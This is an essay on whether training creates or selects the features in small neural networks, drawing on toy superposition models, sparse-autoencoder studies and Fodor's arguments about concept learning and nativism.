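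They also showed this in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm perfectly, even though they could not do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The simplicity of the decoder needed is therefore a better measure of what training adds than whether any decoder works.

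An untrained network's output already depends on its features, so dependence alone doesn't show that a network uses a feature. A better test is to remove the feature's column and check whether the output gets worse.

With ten equally important features in five dimensions, random columns of length 1, no biases and one feature active at a time, an untrained network would on average do better without a given feature's column. A feature's total error is its own reconstruction error plus the false signals it causes in other outputs and those it receives from other features. If a feature with no column has a total error of 1, the average with a column is 1.8 in the basic model and 1.26 in the model with a hidden ReLU. Shorter starting columns can make a feature slightly useful, but compared with having no column they reduce the error by at most 36 per cent in the basic model and 20 per cent with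 the hidden ReLU. After training, the total error on these inputs is zero for a feature in an antipodal pair in the basic model, or with its own neuron in the other model (own calculations).

| | Basic model, untrained | Basic model, trained | Hidden ReLU, untrained | Hidden ReLU, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direction is available | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The input moves the hidden layer | Yes | Only if represented | Usually | Only if represented |
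| An unrestricted decoder can recover the feature | Yes, if few features are active | Only if represented, and not on every input | Usually, if it is active alone | Only if represented, and not always |
| Removing the column makes the output worse | No, or slightly | Yes, if represented | No, or slightly | Yes, if represented |

The argument for selection is right that the directions exist before training. It is also largely right that the hidden layer already responds to the features and that an unrestricted decoder can recover them. Training improves none of this and sometimes makes it worse. It does help the network's own output layer use the features, which depends on how their directions are arranged. The untrained columns overlap in ways that cause errors in the output. Training either removes these overlaps or makes them mostly negative, so that the output ReLU can suppress the interference.

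### The experimenter has already separated the features

The argument for creation has a more serious limit. In these models, each feature is a separate coordinate of the input, and the output ReLU and the loss are also applied to each coordinate separately. The network never has to learn which properties of the data matter, because its inputs and outputs already list them.

Training could not easily find the features if they were mixed, because the model only works when they arrive in a suitable form. Suppose the experimenter replaced the first two features with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. When only the second feature is active, at strength 1, the input becomes (0.71, −0.71). No choice of weights can reproduce this input, because the output ReLU can't return a negative number (own calculation).

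Choosing the features in advance makes the before-and-after comparison possible, but it means these models can't show a network discovering a new property. They can show a network forming a new code for properties that someone else has already identified.

Some of the other small networks come a little closer to discovery. In the absolute-value task, the network receives x_i and is trained to output |x_i|, but its neurons learn to respond separately to the positive and negative parts of x_i, which are neither inputs nor targets. The networks that learned clock addition developed waves of particular frequencies, although their training data contained only hours and sums. In both cases, the task strongly favours these intermediate features and the experimenter could have worked them out in advance, but did not supply them to the network.

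### Networks that have to find the properties themselves

One could reply that this limit applies only to toy models. An image classifier receives pixels and a language model receives pieces of text, so neither has a separate input for "cat" or "sarcasm". If they end up with features for such things, they must have learned them. This is reasonable, but it requires showing that the feature was missing at the start, which is much harder to check without a list of the true features. Even the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues use assumes, as they point out, that the feature directions are already known.

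*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives an example with images of cats and cars. A small network summarises each image as 16 numbers, which a standard method then reduces to a point on a plane. An image's nearest neighbour belongs to the same class about 62 per cent of the time before training and 78 per cent after. If the classes are the same size, guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the random network already separated them slightly and training separated them much better. But the network was trained on labelled images, so the experimenter had specified which distinction it should learn.

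For language models, Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and randomised networks is more relevant. Random weights can preserve structure already in the text, because multiplying a sum of feature directions by a random matrix gives a sum of the same features along new directions.

To look for signs of learning, Heap and colleagues measured how many words or word fragments activated each candidate feature. In the randomised models, candidate features tended to respond to only one or a few, even in later layers, while in the trained models the number grew from layer to layer. We would expect this if training builds features that depend on context. But this count is only a rough measure of abstraction, because a feature that responded to an arbitrary mixture of words would also score highly.

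Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed features through the training of two Pythia language models. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each model at each of seven points, starting before the first update, and matched features between points by comparing which pieces of text activated them. About 50 features in each model stayed stable for most of training, and removing them together did more damage than removing similar numbers of other features.

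About a third of these stable features were already weakly active before training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, 73 per cent were present in the smaller model and 59 per cent in the larger one. Stecher and colleagues interpret this as selection, in which the data determine early which features survive and the rest of training adjusts their directions. They say their evidence is correlational.

Even if we accept the matching, about two-thirds of the stable features were not detected at the start, so the result doesn't support the view that training only selects existing directions. The definition also partly explains why stable features appear early. A feature counted only if it was stable at four or more of the six later checkpoints, which excluded any that formed near the end of training.

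In the smaller model, removing the 32 stable features with reasonably clear descriptions raised the loss by only 0.001 nats, while removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91. Many of those 19 responded to encoding errors and fragments of characters, which are so close to the raw input that a random network could plausibly respond to them. If these are also the features that were active before training, we can infer little from them about whether more abstract features were active then.

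The directions of the stable features changed a great deal after step 1,000, while the text that activated them changed much less. When Stecher and colleagues put the early directions back into the final autoencoder, the loss rose about as much as when they removed the features. The arrangement might have formed later, or the whole hidden space might have rotated during training, which would change every direction without changing any overlap. Comparing the overlaps between features at each checkpoint, which the Gram matrix contains in the toy model, would help distinguish these explanations (own inference).

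The sparse autoencoders used to find features add a further difficulty, because they also start from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. In one case, where the autoencoders had 131,000 candidate features for a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. A feature that appears at one checkpoint and not at the next may therefore reflect a change in the autoencoder rather than in the network.

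*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a similar problem with transcoders, tools that imitate a layer of a network using many sparse features. In one training setup, features that matched neurons had moved far from their random starting directions, but the other features often had not. The median cosine similarity between these other features and their starting directions was 0.48, and for many it was above 0.8. In such cases, a direction that existed before training might have existed only in the transcoder.

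For good evidence of discovery, researchers would test for a property that depends on many words together and is not visible in any one of them. They would choose a simple kind of decoder in advance and show that it fails to find the property in many randomly initialised networks but succeeds after training. They would also need to show that removing the feature changes the network's behaviour in the expected way. If the same decoder found the property before training, that would support selection instead.

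A modified toy model could test this more directly. Heap and colleagues generated data from known features, mixed them and passed the mixture through a small untrained network. A network trained on such mixtures, without the original features as inputs or targets, would have to separate them itself. The experimenter would still know the original features and could look for them in the weights before and after training.

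## Would this count as learning a new concept on Fodor's view?

By 2008 Jerry Fodor held that nobody ever learns a concept. His argument is about what learning could be, so comparing a network's weights before and after training can't refute it on its own. But the comparison can show which steps of the argument hold for a system in which we can inspect every weight.

### Three versions of the argument

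In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor distinguished learning a concept from merely acquiring one. Someone might acquire a concept through a blow to the head or brain surgery, but that wouldn't be learning, because in learning, experience has to provide evidence for what the learner ends up with. Fodor thought that only forming and testing hypotheses could meet this requirement.

*Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002) explains the difficulty with a sorting experiment. A subject decides whether each card is "flurg", and the experimenter tells her whether she is right. If "flurg" means green, she succeeds once she hypothesizes that the flurg cards are the green ones. But she needs the concept GREEN to form that hypothesis (capitals mark concepts), so the experiment can't give her that concept. It can only teach her what "flurg" applies to.

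A learner might still build new concepts out of old ones. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) gives the example of LIFT, where x lifts y if x causes y to go up. Fodor's conclusion in 1975 was therefore about expressive power. He argued that learning can't enable a mind to express anything it couldn't already express by combining its existing concepts.

In a 1981 essay, Fodor added the empirical claim that most concepts expressed by single words have no parts. One of his examples was the verb "paint", where every repair to the definition seems to lead to another counterexample. Defining it as covering something with paint fails because an exploding paint factory covers the spectators with paint without painting them. Adding that someone must do it intentionally doesn't fix the definition, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel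 with paint, but he painted a picture on the ceiling, not the ceiling itself.

Fodor also rejected the idea that concepts are prototypes, or descriptions of typical cases, because prototypes don't combine properly. A typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. If word-sized concepts have no parts, nobody can assemble them from simpler ones, so he concluded that they are innate, including CARBURETOR. At the end of the essay he admitted that he was not convinced himself.

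In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor dropped the claim about parts. He argued that to test whether certain things are the green or triangular ones, a learner must already be able to think of things as green or triangular, which means she already has the complex concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. He concluded that no concept of any kind can be learned. But he no longer inferred that all concepts are innate, because people might acquire them in some other way.

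Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, answer this version with the example of a dancer who watches a class rehearse a long sequence of moves and corrects her idea of it piece by piece. When she notices the last missing move, she has all the evidence she needs, but she puts the whole sequence together only afterward. She gathered the evidence before she had the finished concept, so gathering it can't have required that concept.

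### Does gradient descent confirm hypotheses?

Rule and Piantadosi extend Fodor's argument to neural networks. On this reading, the architecture defines a space of possible weights, and each setting of the weights is a hypothesis about how to turn inputs into outputs. Training only shifts support among hypotheses that were already in the space.

This is a good description of the Bayesian method that Chen and colleagues applied to the toy model, where the examples only change the probabilities of weight settings that were there from the start. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single setting of the weights, without ever setting out the pentagon as a candidate to compare with a hexagon (own inference).

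Someone could call this implicit hypothesis testing, since each step responds to evidence about how well the weights perform. Margolis and Laurence consider a similar move for human learning and point out that it wouldn't help Fodor. His charge of circularity holds only if the learner represents the correct hypothesis before confirming it, and if the testing is only implicit, there is no reason to think she does.

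Fodor could answer that gradient descent is then not learning. The psychologist Susan Carey, in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, gives a counterexample from animals. An animal that falls ill some time after eating a new food will then avoid that food. One trial is enough, and the animal doesn't choose between hypotheses. For Carey, a learning process is a computation that changes representations in response to relevant information. A scientist must be able to see that the information is relevant, but the animal doesn't have to evaluate it.

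Margolis and Laurence list some typical marks of learning without defining it. The environment causes the change, the system has the function of changing in that way, and what the learner experiences is related in content to what it acquires. Training a toy model has the first two marks, since the inputs drive the changes and the experimenter built the procedure to reduce error. Whether it has the third depends on whether anything in the network has content (own inference).

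### Learning and triggering

In 1981 Fodor thought that simple concepts were either available at birth or triggered. A triggered concept is latent until an experience releases it through what he called a brute-causal process, which involves no reasoning. On this view, biology determines both which simple concepts we can have and which experiences can release them.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, separates learning from triggering by asking where the information in the result came from. Half an hour after birth, babies already prefer to look at moving patterns arranged like a face. They have had no time to learn this, so the information must come from evolution. Later a baby recognises a particular man, John. Evolution can't have supplied the details of John's face, so the baby must have extracted them from seeing him. If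 seeing John merely triggered the concept, it would be an accident that only John could trigger it.

The same test gives a fairly clear answer for much of the toy models' geometry (own inference). The experimenter draws the starting weights at random, independently of the data, so anything the final weights reflect about the data must have come from training. In the word network of Prieto and colleagues, the months formed a circle in calendar order. Twelve items can be arranged in a circle in about 20 million orders, counting rotations and reflections as the same order (own calculation), and random starting weights make none of these more likely than the others.

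A trigger is also all-or-nothing, but the toy models respond by degrees. For example, the corners of a pentagon shifted when Elhage and colleagues changed how often one feature was active.

But when features are identical, the starting weights or accidents of sampling determine which ones form a pair, so by Fodor's standard the network has acquired that pairing without learning it. The inputs also carry no information about a feature's importance, which affects the network only through the loss, where some errors are weighted more than others. One arrangement can therefore be partly learned from the inputs, partly imposed by the training signal and partly due to chance (own inference).

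Fodor saw that if concept acquisition is brute-causal, he had to explain why people get DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not from giraffes. In 1998 he answered that being a doorknob partly consists in causing minds like ours to acquire that concept. Margolis and Laurence reply that this is puzzling only because Fodor had ruled out the obvious explanation, that doorknobs provide information about doorknobs.

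### Attractors in an innate landscape

In 2008, Fodor proposed that people acquire concepts in two stages. First they learn a stereotype, a statistical summary of what the instances tend to be like. Then an automatic process in the brain turns the stereotype into a concept. He suggested thinking of concepts as attractors in a landscape. A stereotype that comes close enough to an attractor ends up there, much as a ball near a valley rolls to the bottom. According to Rule and Piantadosi, he thought the landscape's initial shape was innate but that maturation and learning, among other things, might change it.

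Of all Fodor's proposals, this comes closest to the toy models. Their loss has minima such as the pentagon and the hexagon, and gradient descent moves nearby weights toward them. The main difference is that the shape of the toy models' landscape depends on data (own inference). The loss is an average error over inputs, so without data there is no landscape. Even with the same architecture and starting weights, making two features active more often can move the lowest point from representing them as an antipodal pair to dropping one of them.

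The polygons that Henighan and colleagues found are an even clearer case. When the training set was small, each corner was a single training example. The experimenters generated these examples at random, so nobody could have built attractors for them into the network beforehand.

A nativist could fall back on the claim that the rule for turning data into a loss landscape is innate. The ReLU, the number of hidden dimensions and the form of the loss determine which landscape the data will produce, and they explain why unrelated sparse features form polygons in this network but not in a linear one. But such a rule is only a disposition to respond to data in certain ways, which anything that learns must have, and it treats all features alike. Fodor's position in 1998 was much stronger, since he held that people have a separate innate disposition for each concept they can acquire. Shea objects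 that this still makes far too much innate.

The six-feature training run that Elhage and colleagues described had something like Fodor's two stages. The network first learned the principal components, which are a statistical summary, and then the bundled directions split apart and settled into an octahedron. But gradient descent on the same loss produced both stages, so learning never gave way to another process (own inference).

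Margolis and Laurence think the two-stage account undermines itself. If people learn stereotypes by testing hypotheses, Fodor's circularity argument applies to stereotypes too, so they can't be learned. If people learn stereotypes some other way, they might learn concepts that way too. Stereotypes also don't determine which concept a person acquires. The best examples of basic colours are much the same across cultures, but the boundaries between colours differ, and children pick up the local boundaries with their language.

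### Learning a concept that has no parts

Laurence and Margolis approach the puzzle by asking what has to be true of someone who has a concept, and how it could become true. They illustrate this with Fodor's own theory of content, on which a mental symbol means zebra if zebras reliably cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because zebras do. For example, a horse in poor light may set off the symbol by mistake. Horses wouldn't set it off if zebras didn't, but zebras would still set it off if horses never did. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence.

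Something in the mind has to keep the symbol linked to zebras, and Laurence and Margolis call this a sustaining mechanism. A child who sees her first zebra creates a new symbol and stores the animal's shape, markings and movements with it. She also assumes that animals of one kind share some hidden nature, so she will stop applying the symbol to a horse once she finds out what it is. She can do all this without already having the concept ZEBRA, and she never defines it in terms of other concepts, so the concept she learns has no parts.

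Fodor replied that she has learned only the beliefs and has merely acquired the concept along with them. The ancient Greeks could think about stars while believing they were holes in the heavens, so false beliefs can connect a concept to the right thing. Margolis and Laurence answer that odd cases don't help him, because he claimed that learning a concept is impossible and so has to rule out the ordinary cases too.

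A trained toy model passes a version of the asymmetric-dependence test (own inference). In the pentagon of Chen and colleagues, a feature active at full strength also causes a false response of about 0.14 in the output of each neighbour (own calculation). If a neighbour had never occurred in the data, training would still have made an output respond to its own feature. If the output's own feature had never occurred, the correct output would always have been zero, and training would have removed the response to the neighbour as well. The false response therefore depends on the true one but not the reverse, whereas random starting weights show no such dependence.

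This test depends on what training would have done with different data. Shea applies Fodor's theory to a trained network in much the same way, but notes that it isn't clear how to assess the counterfactuals the theory needs.

There is an important difference from the child, however. She opens a new symbol, while the toy network never adds a column to W.

Carey argues that animals and children learn new primitives and that this increases what they can express. One of her examples, as Rule and Piantadosi recount it, is the indigo bunting, a bird that navigates by the stars. A bunting that grows up without seeing the night sky never learns to navigate, and one raised under a false sky in a planetarium can be disoriented for life. Rule and Piantadosi doubt that this is a new concept, because the bird may already have a representation of the north star and only need to fill in where the star is.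 The same doubt applies to the toy model, because its columns are all in place before the first training step (own inference).

Carey was replying to the philosopher Georges Rey, who distinguishes possessing a concept from having it manifest. A manifest concept is available for thought now, while a possessed one could become manifest through some process of development. On Rey's view, learning can make concepts manifest but can't add to the concepts a mind possesses. Carey calls this sense of possession "unproblematic, but empty", because even the strongest opponent of innate ideas would agree that, in this sense, people possess at birth all the concepts they later have.

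An untrained network possesses a pentagon in Rey's sense, because some setting of its weights is a pentagon (own inference). The philosopher Deigan sets a more demanding standard, which Rule and Piantadosi also describe. He argues that learners that generate hypotheses at random can't represent a hypothesis until they can reliably return to it. An untrained network fails this standard, because random weights hardly ever come close to a regular pentagon.

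The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf proposed a mechanism that turns an indirect representation into a direct one. In Rule and Piantadosi's example, someone thinks of a sandwich only as THE THING I HAD FOR LUNCH, then introduces a new symbol, SANDWICH, and can still use it to think about sandwiches when lunch is pizza. The new symbol picks out a property that the old description captured only by accident.

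Something similar happens in the six-feature run (own inference). Before the bundled directions split, the hidden layer represents each feature mainly as a member of its set. Afterwards, each feature has a direction that can represent its own strength. The parallel is incomplete because Weiskopf's learner introduces the new symbol herself, whereas the toy network had a separate column and target for each feature from the start.

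### Fodor's answer to connectionism

Connectionists model the mind with neural networks and hold that mental representations are distributed. Fodor asked what they are distributed over. If they are distributed over neurons, he thought, connectionism only describes how brains implement a psychological theory and doesn't offer a new one. If they are distributed over other representations, such as units that stand for small features of a thing, connectionism is the old project of building concepts out of simpler ones, which he believed had failed.

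Laurence and Margolis partly agree. They think connectionist models have no special advantage in answering Fodor, and that models reducing concepts to "microfeatures" face the same objections he raises against definitions and prototypes.

Shea argues that Fodor overlooked a third answer. The units of an untrained network carry information, in the sense that their activity correlates with various things in the input. Such correlations are everywhere, and they aren't representations, which can be right or wrong, but training can build representations out of them.

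His main example is NETtalk, a network from 1987 that learned to turn English text into speech sounds. The activity of its hidden layer showed no relevant grouping before training, but afterward it fell into one region for vowels and another for consonants, and the output layer used the difference. This grouping did not come from defining vowels in terms of letters or from reasoning from the text to the idea of a vowel. A psychologist can still explain what happened by describing correlations and how training acted on them.

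According to Shea, Fodor assumed that any psychological explanation of a new representation must show how it follows from the contents of earlier ones. On that assumption, neurons and other representations seem to be the only things that could explain a new representation, and any representation not acquired by rational inference seems innate. But NETtalk's representations of vowels are distributed over units that need not represent anything individually, and these units explain how the representations developed.

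The formation of a pentagon fits Shea's main claim well (own inference), because its explanation refers to errors, overlaps and sparsity, and would be the same whatever the features stood for. On his argument, the starting columns also play a purely causal role, contributing numbers to the result. Under gradient descent, every trained column is a weighted sum of the starting columns, which might seem to favour Fodor because it looks like making new representations out of old ones. But if the column for feature 5 contains some of the starting columns for features 3 and 7, it doesn't come to mean a mixture of those features.

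Shea's account of distribution fits the basic model less well. He explains development at the level of single units, but under gradient flow, rotating the hidden layer would change every unit's activity without changing how the arrangement develops. The version with a ReLU on each hidden neuron fits his account better, because individual neurons do affect the course of training in that version (own inference).

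### What a feature direction is about

A direction in the hidden layer is a vehicle, which may or may not have content. Shea favours a theory he calls infotel semantics. It holds that, of the many things a trained state correlates with, its content is the one that explains why training made the system behave as it does. For example, NETtalk's outputs represent speech sounds because the modellers measured its errors against speech sounds.

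By the same reasoning, output 12 of a toy model represents the value of input 12, and so does the direction W_12 once the output depends on it (own inference). The experimenter chose the standard, but given that standard, it is a fact about the network that this direction carries this value and that the output uses it. This doesn't settle what input 12 stands for outside the network. Its values came from a random number generator, and naming it "floppy ears" changes nothing in the network. In the word data of Prieto and colleagues, an input does record something outside the network, namely whether "December" occurs in a passage, but that connects it to the word rather than the month.

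If this is right, the basic model gains a new vehicle for an old content. Its input layer already has a separate unit for every feature, and training adds a compressed way of carrying the same values. Fodor could therefore accept everything about the model's geometry and still deny that it had gained a concept (own inference). Other networks don't start with a unit for each feature. Shea describes a colour classifier whose 96 input units encode twelve light readings as binary numbers, with eight units per reading, so no unit represents anything by itself. NETtalk's inputs and targets did not include the category of vowels. Among the small networks, the nearest equivalents are those that split features into positive and negative parts or learned waves for adding hours on a clock.

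Fodor would also have doubted that a feature direction is a concept. For him, concepts are the parts of thoughts, and they have to combine in a structured way. Rule and Piantadosi use the example of BLUE SKY, which is a sky, and SKY BLUE, which is a shade. If SKY and BLUE were two features of a toy model, activating both at given strengths would always give the same vector sum, which wouldn't show which concept modified the other (own inference). Shea allows for simpler representations, which can be correct or incorrect without being made of concepts, and he thinks the nativist argument applies equally to them. A toy model is a better test of that broader argument than of Fodor's claims about human concepts.

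### Expressive power and degrees of possession

Rule and Piantadosi reject three of Fodor's assumptions, beginning with one about expressive power. They argue that human minds are Turing-universal, meaning that they could carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. If concepts are computations, such a mind cannot gain expressive power, so learning a concept must consist in something else.

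Because real minds have limited memory, learning can extend what they can express. A mind that can combine only five symbols at once can't form a concept that needs six. But if it groups the six into two chunks of three and names each chunk, it needs to combine only two symbols to form the concept.

Neither half of this reply applies to the toy models (own inference). They are not Turing-universal, because they perform a fixed series of multiplications and additions followed by a ReLU. Their architecture fixes which functions they can compute, and training cannot add any, so Fodor's 1975 claim about expressive power is true of them. They also don't form chunks in the required sense. When a network merges two correlated features into one direction, it saves space but discards the difference between them, so it can distinguish fewer inputs.

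Rule and Piantadosi's point about structure applies more directly. A concept that isn't made of simpler concepts may still have parts of another kind, as a character in a text file consists of bits rather than smaller characters. Similarly, a feature direction in five dimensions consists of five numbers, none of which has to represent anything (own inference). This blocks the 1981 argument's inference that a concept without conceptual parts can't be constructed. Rule and Piantadosi concede that their point doesn't affect the 2008 argument, which doesn't rely on that inference.

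Their answer to the 2008 version is to treat possession as a matter of degree. Let T be the information needed to specify a concept, and R the information that a learner must still take from its environment to represent it. The degree of possession is then

T − R

Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor has to get nearly all of them from the typist. One with an unlabelled button for each of the book's 4,850 or so sentences needs only the order of the buttons, which takes about 52,400 bits, so the program already contains 91 per cent of the text (own calculation; Rule and Piantadosi's figure of 36,316 uses the natural logarithm, which gives nats, not bits). Both programs can produce the same texts, so their expressive power is equal.

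The formula gives very different results for two arrangements in the toy models (own calculations). Specifying the order of twelve months around a circle takes about 24 bits. Random starting weights contain none of this information, so T and R are equal and the degree of possession is zero. Specifying which 60 of 400 identical features form 30 pairs, and which features are partners, takes about 374 bits. Under gradient descent on the average loss, the starting weights fully determine the pairing, so R is zero and the network possesses the pairing completely before training.

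The second result shows a weakness in the measure, which counts the pairing as fully possessed even though the pairing came from random numbers and isn't knowledge of anything. Fodor would have objected instead that the measure counts any change that makes a concept easier to select as partly acquiring that concept. He held that gathering evidence changes what people believe using concepts they already have. Rule and Piantadosi accept that such changes count as partial acquisition and conclude that concept learning is commonplace.
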